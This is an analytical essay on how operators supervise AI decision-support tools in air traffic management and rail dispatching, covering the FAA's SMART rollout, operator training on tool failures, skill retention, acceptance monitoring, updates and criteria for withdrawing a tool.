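American air traffic managers have had little time to learn their newest tool, SMART. It uses machine learning and about 200 data streams to predict congestion and suggest routes and departure times. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer beside existing systems, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The supplier, Air Space Intelligence, has a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

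The dates below come from *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) and *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* (MeriTalk).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | Use begins around Washington, with a 90-day validation period planned |
| October | The FAA adds the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions |
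| 10 November | The FAA extends SMART to all 22 en-route centres, on day 50 |
| 13 November | A telecommunications failure stops departures nationwide; the FAA rules out SMART as a cause |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for evidence that the FAA validated the tool |
| 1 December | The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, tells Congress that validation with airlines is continuing |

Officials say that people review every suggestion the SMART tool makes. According to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, staff at a dedicated operations centre review suggestions around the clock before they go any further, and local facilities can then reject them. The airline can also decline the new route. Three reviews are a strong safeguard only if each reviewer looks for something different, such as weather, sector staffing or fuel on board, and does not leave the checking to the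 others.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in September that it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing SMART (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). The FAA could still have consulted individual controllers. Members of Congress wrote on 9 October that, according to several sources, frontline staff had heard about the launch only days in advance or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Officials say that testing and staff training came before the expansion beyond Washington. Both accounts could be true if most of the training took place between the launch and the expansion.

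**Public evidence on reliance.** The only acceptance figure published by early December seems to come from Delta Air Lines, which told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 per cent. The newspaper does not make clear what period this covers, or whether the eight rejected recommendations were worse than the 50 accepted. The operations centre had presumably filtered the software's suggestions first. If it had discarded 42 others, people would have accepted only half of what the software produced.

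The FAA's reported benefits do not fill this gap. On 10 November it said that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since September, or fewer than four a day, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Delta counted 29 of its own flights that took SMART reroutes in Atlanta on 4 November. If both counts use the same definition, those flights make up about a sixth of the total, and some centres may have had almost no practice with the tool. The average savings also leave out rejected reroutes and any delay that the rerouted flights caused to others.

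At the December hearing, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights to Washington's Reagan National airport to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. Shadow operation is a good way to test a claim like this. Evaluators could feed the tool the data from that day and see what it would have recommended, and when. They would also need to count the days when it would have sent flights around a storm that never came.

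The FAA can reasonably defend introducing SMART faster than it would a tool that recommends turns to controllers. Bedford says that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, and that airlines and others wanted to try it on more routes. A poor reroute mostly wastes time and fuel, and people can reject it well before it matters. The risk to safety is indirect. For example, too many reroutes could put more aircraft in a sector than its controller can handle.

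This argument supports easier conditions for moving to the next stage, but some conditions are still needed. When asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named no specific ones, according to MeriTalk. He said that a safety officer was part of the project and repeated that the tool was separate from controllers' systems. Unless the FAA has unpublished benchmarks, it is hard to see what result could have stopped the expansion. Even the full 90 days would have ended on 20 December, before the tool had been used through a summer thunderstorm season.

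### DB InfraGO's digital workflow

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs most of Germany's rail network, is extending an AI assistant for train dispatchers and plans a fully digital workflow by 2027. Once an assistant is part of a fully digital workflow, dispatchers may have no older method to return to. By contrast, if SMART is as separate as Bedford says, the FAA could switch it off and controllers would go on working as before.

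Before the railway removes the old procedures in the last stage, it should therefore require dispatchers to manage a serious disruption in a simulator with the assistant switched off. The test should include dispatchers who joined after the assistant arrived. Experienced staff might pass easily because they remember the old way, so their results would not show how well the control room could cope without the assistant in ten years' time.

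### Training with the tool's failures

The controller who had been caught out learned about the tool's weakness while handling live traffic. If a tool makes an error about every 17 hours, and there are ten equally common kinds, an operator will meet each kind only about once in 170 hours. She may not recognise it when she does, but a trainer can show her all ten kinds in an afternoon.

Practice should mix the tool's failures with correct advice, because an exercise made up only of errors would teach operators to reject everything. For the junction tool, one exercise could contain a correct recommendation, one that is wrong because of a phone call the tool has no record of, and a conflict for which it gives no alert. After each case, the trainer asks the dispatcher what she checked and shows her which item on the screen would have revealed whether the tool was right. The trainer should also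 tell her how often each error occurs in service, because seeing ten in an afternoon makes errors seem much more common than they are.

Operators benefit most from learning when the tool fails. A dispatcher who knows that it does not account for temporary speed limits until the next morning can choose which recommendations to check, which a general warning about mistakes would not help her do. Even passive teaching can help if it is this specific, as the slides and reference card did for busy volunteers in the flow management experiment. Operators should also practise applying what they have learned in a simulator under a realistic workload, because reading a slide does not show whether they will remember it while a driver is on the phone.

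Training also has to cover the tool's settings. At Witham, in Essex, signallers did not know how an option for setting routes changed the warning time at a level crossing.

Suppose a signaller has two options for a train approaching a level crossing. With the first, the warning lights start when the train is 900 metres away, and at 30 metres a second it arrives 30 seconds later. With the second, they start at 2,700 metres, and the wait is 90 seconds. Someone used to waiting half a minute may decide that the lights are faulty and cross. With both options, the route sets, the train runs and no alarm sounds, so the signaller's screen looks normal. She cannot learn the difference from experience because it affects people she can't see. Designers should state the effect beside the option, and trainers should test whether signallers can explain it.

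### Keeping the skill to work without the tool

An operator who rarely makes decisions may lose the ability to judge the tool's decisions and to take over from it. Procter and Rouncefield report that British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. They warn that moving controllers into a purely supervisory role could erode their skills, and suggest rotating roles and continued hands-on controlling.

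If supervising a software agent counted towards the 14 hours, a controller could stay qualified without giving any instructions. A regulator that allows such agents should therefore specify which hours count.

The number of hours is also a poor measure of how difficult they are. If a serious disruption comes once in 50 hours of work on average, an operator who works 14 hours a month without the tool will handle none by hand in about three months out of four. She will keep her routine skills but lose the ones she would need most if the tool failed.

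Switching the tool off in live traffic gives operators realistic practice, but regular manual shifts would probably delay trains, since signallers in Balfe's simulator experiment did better with ARS than under manual control. It makes sense to practise routine work live, at times when delays do little harm, and disruptions in a simulator. An air traffic controller can practise finding conflicts without losing the protection of a detection tool. She searches the sector first, and the tool shows a conflict only if she has not marked it by a set time.

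### Monitoring acceptance and checking

Monitoring starts with the acceptance rate, split by situation. The table shows invented figures for a dispatching tool that makes 1,000 recommendations a month. A panel reviews a sample and estimates that 95 per cent of the tool's advice is sound in normal traffic and 75 per cent during engineering work, and that neither figure has changed.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
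|---|---|---|
| Accepted in normal traffic, of 900 | 830 | 870 |
| Accepted during engineering work, of 100 | 70 | 93 |
| Accepted overall | 90% | 96% |
| Median time to accept, normal traffic | 25 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Median time to accept, engineering work | 40 seconds | 11 seconds |

The overall acceptance rate has risen by six points, but some of the accepted recommendations were wrong. During engineering work, only 75 of the 100 recommendations were sound and dispatchers accepted 93, so they must have accepted at least 18 of the 25 wrong ones, or 72 per cent. In month 1 they accepted 70, so they may not have accepted any wrong ones. This method gives only a minimum, and any error in the panel's estimate will affect the result, but nobody has to decide whether each acceptance was right.

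Shorter checking times in normal traffic may only mean that dispatchers have become quicker at reading the screen. But checking times during engineering work have fallen to almost the same level, although the advice is much worse then, which suggests that dispatchers no longer distinguish between the two situations. The next step is to ask them why and to repeat the simulator test with inserted errors.

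The panel has to review enough cases to notice when the tool gets worse. Suppose the share of its recommendations that are wrong rises from 2 per cent to 5. A panel that reviews 100 random recommendations a month, and raises the alarm if five or more are wrong, has a 56 per cent chance of noticing in a given month. If it reviews 400 and raises the alarm at 14, the chance is about 94 per cent. Both rules give a false alarm in 5 per cent of months or fewer. Few organisations can spare experts to review 400 cases, so it may be better to concentrate reviews on the situations in which a wrong recommendation would do most harm.

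### Workarounds, near misses and updates

Some problems do not appear in the acceptance log. For example, when signallers use reminders to stop ARS from setting a route, trains run well and the software appears to be working. Supervisors should ask each watch or shift what workarounds it uses, and treat the answers as a list of faults to fix. If supervisors ban the workarounds, operators will keep using them but stop mentioning them.

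The same applies to errors that an operator catches. If a controller notices that a recommended turn leads towards a third aircraft and gives a different one, there is no incident to investigate. Her report could still warn colleagues and help the developers find the cause, but she has to believe that reporting is safe. In the American case, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, the letter of 24 November cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about SMART's rapid deployment, and the FAA declined to comment. Those reports may be wrong, but staff who believe them will be less likely to report the tool's errors.

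An update can make operators' knowledge of the tool out of date even if accuracy stays the same. For example, the old and new versions might each be wrong in 50 of 1,000 recorded cases, with no errors in common. The weak spots that operators had learned would be gone, and the new version would make 50 errors that the old one did not. Controllers who have learned to double-check the tool's advice on climbing aircraft will keep doing so, while the new version makes its mistakes with descending ones.

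Before each update, the organisation should run both versions on the same recorded traffic and identify the cases where their advice differs. Operators can then see the most important differences before they start using the new version. If there are many differences, the tool should return to shadow operation for a while. The old version should remain available in case the organisation has to withdraw the new one quickly.

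### When to withdraw the tool

People who have spent years on a tool will find reasons to keep it, so the organisation should agree in advance on what would make it stop. For the dispatching tool, the rules could look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong recommendation contributes to an accident, or would have done if somebody had not caught it at the last moment | Switch off that function at once and investigate |
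| The share of wrong advice in one situation passes the agreed limit | Switch the tool off in that situation only |
| Dispatchers miss more inserted errors in the regular simulator test than the limit allows | Return to limited use, with more time for checking or fewer recommendations |
| A data source fails | The software stops making recommendations that depend on it, and says so |

The first rule includes near misses because waiting for an accident would mean relying on somebody to catch the error every time. The third rule applies even if the tool's accuracy hasn't dropped, because the organisation approved the tool on the understanding that dispatchers would catch its mistakes.

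A railway also has to be able to switch ARS off on an ordinary working day. If it has used ARS to give each signaller twice as much track, a manager who switches it off at eight in the morning will not have enough people to set the routes by hand. The railway should keep a list of staff it can call in and of trains it would cancel first. It should also rehearse a switch-off at least once a year, starting on a quiet night, and record how many signallers it needed.
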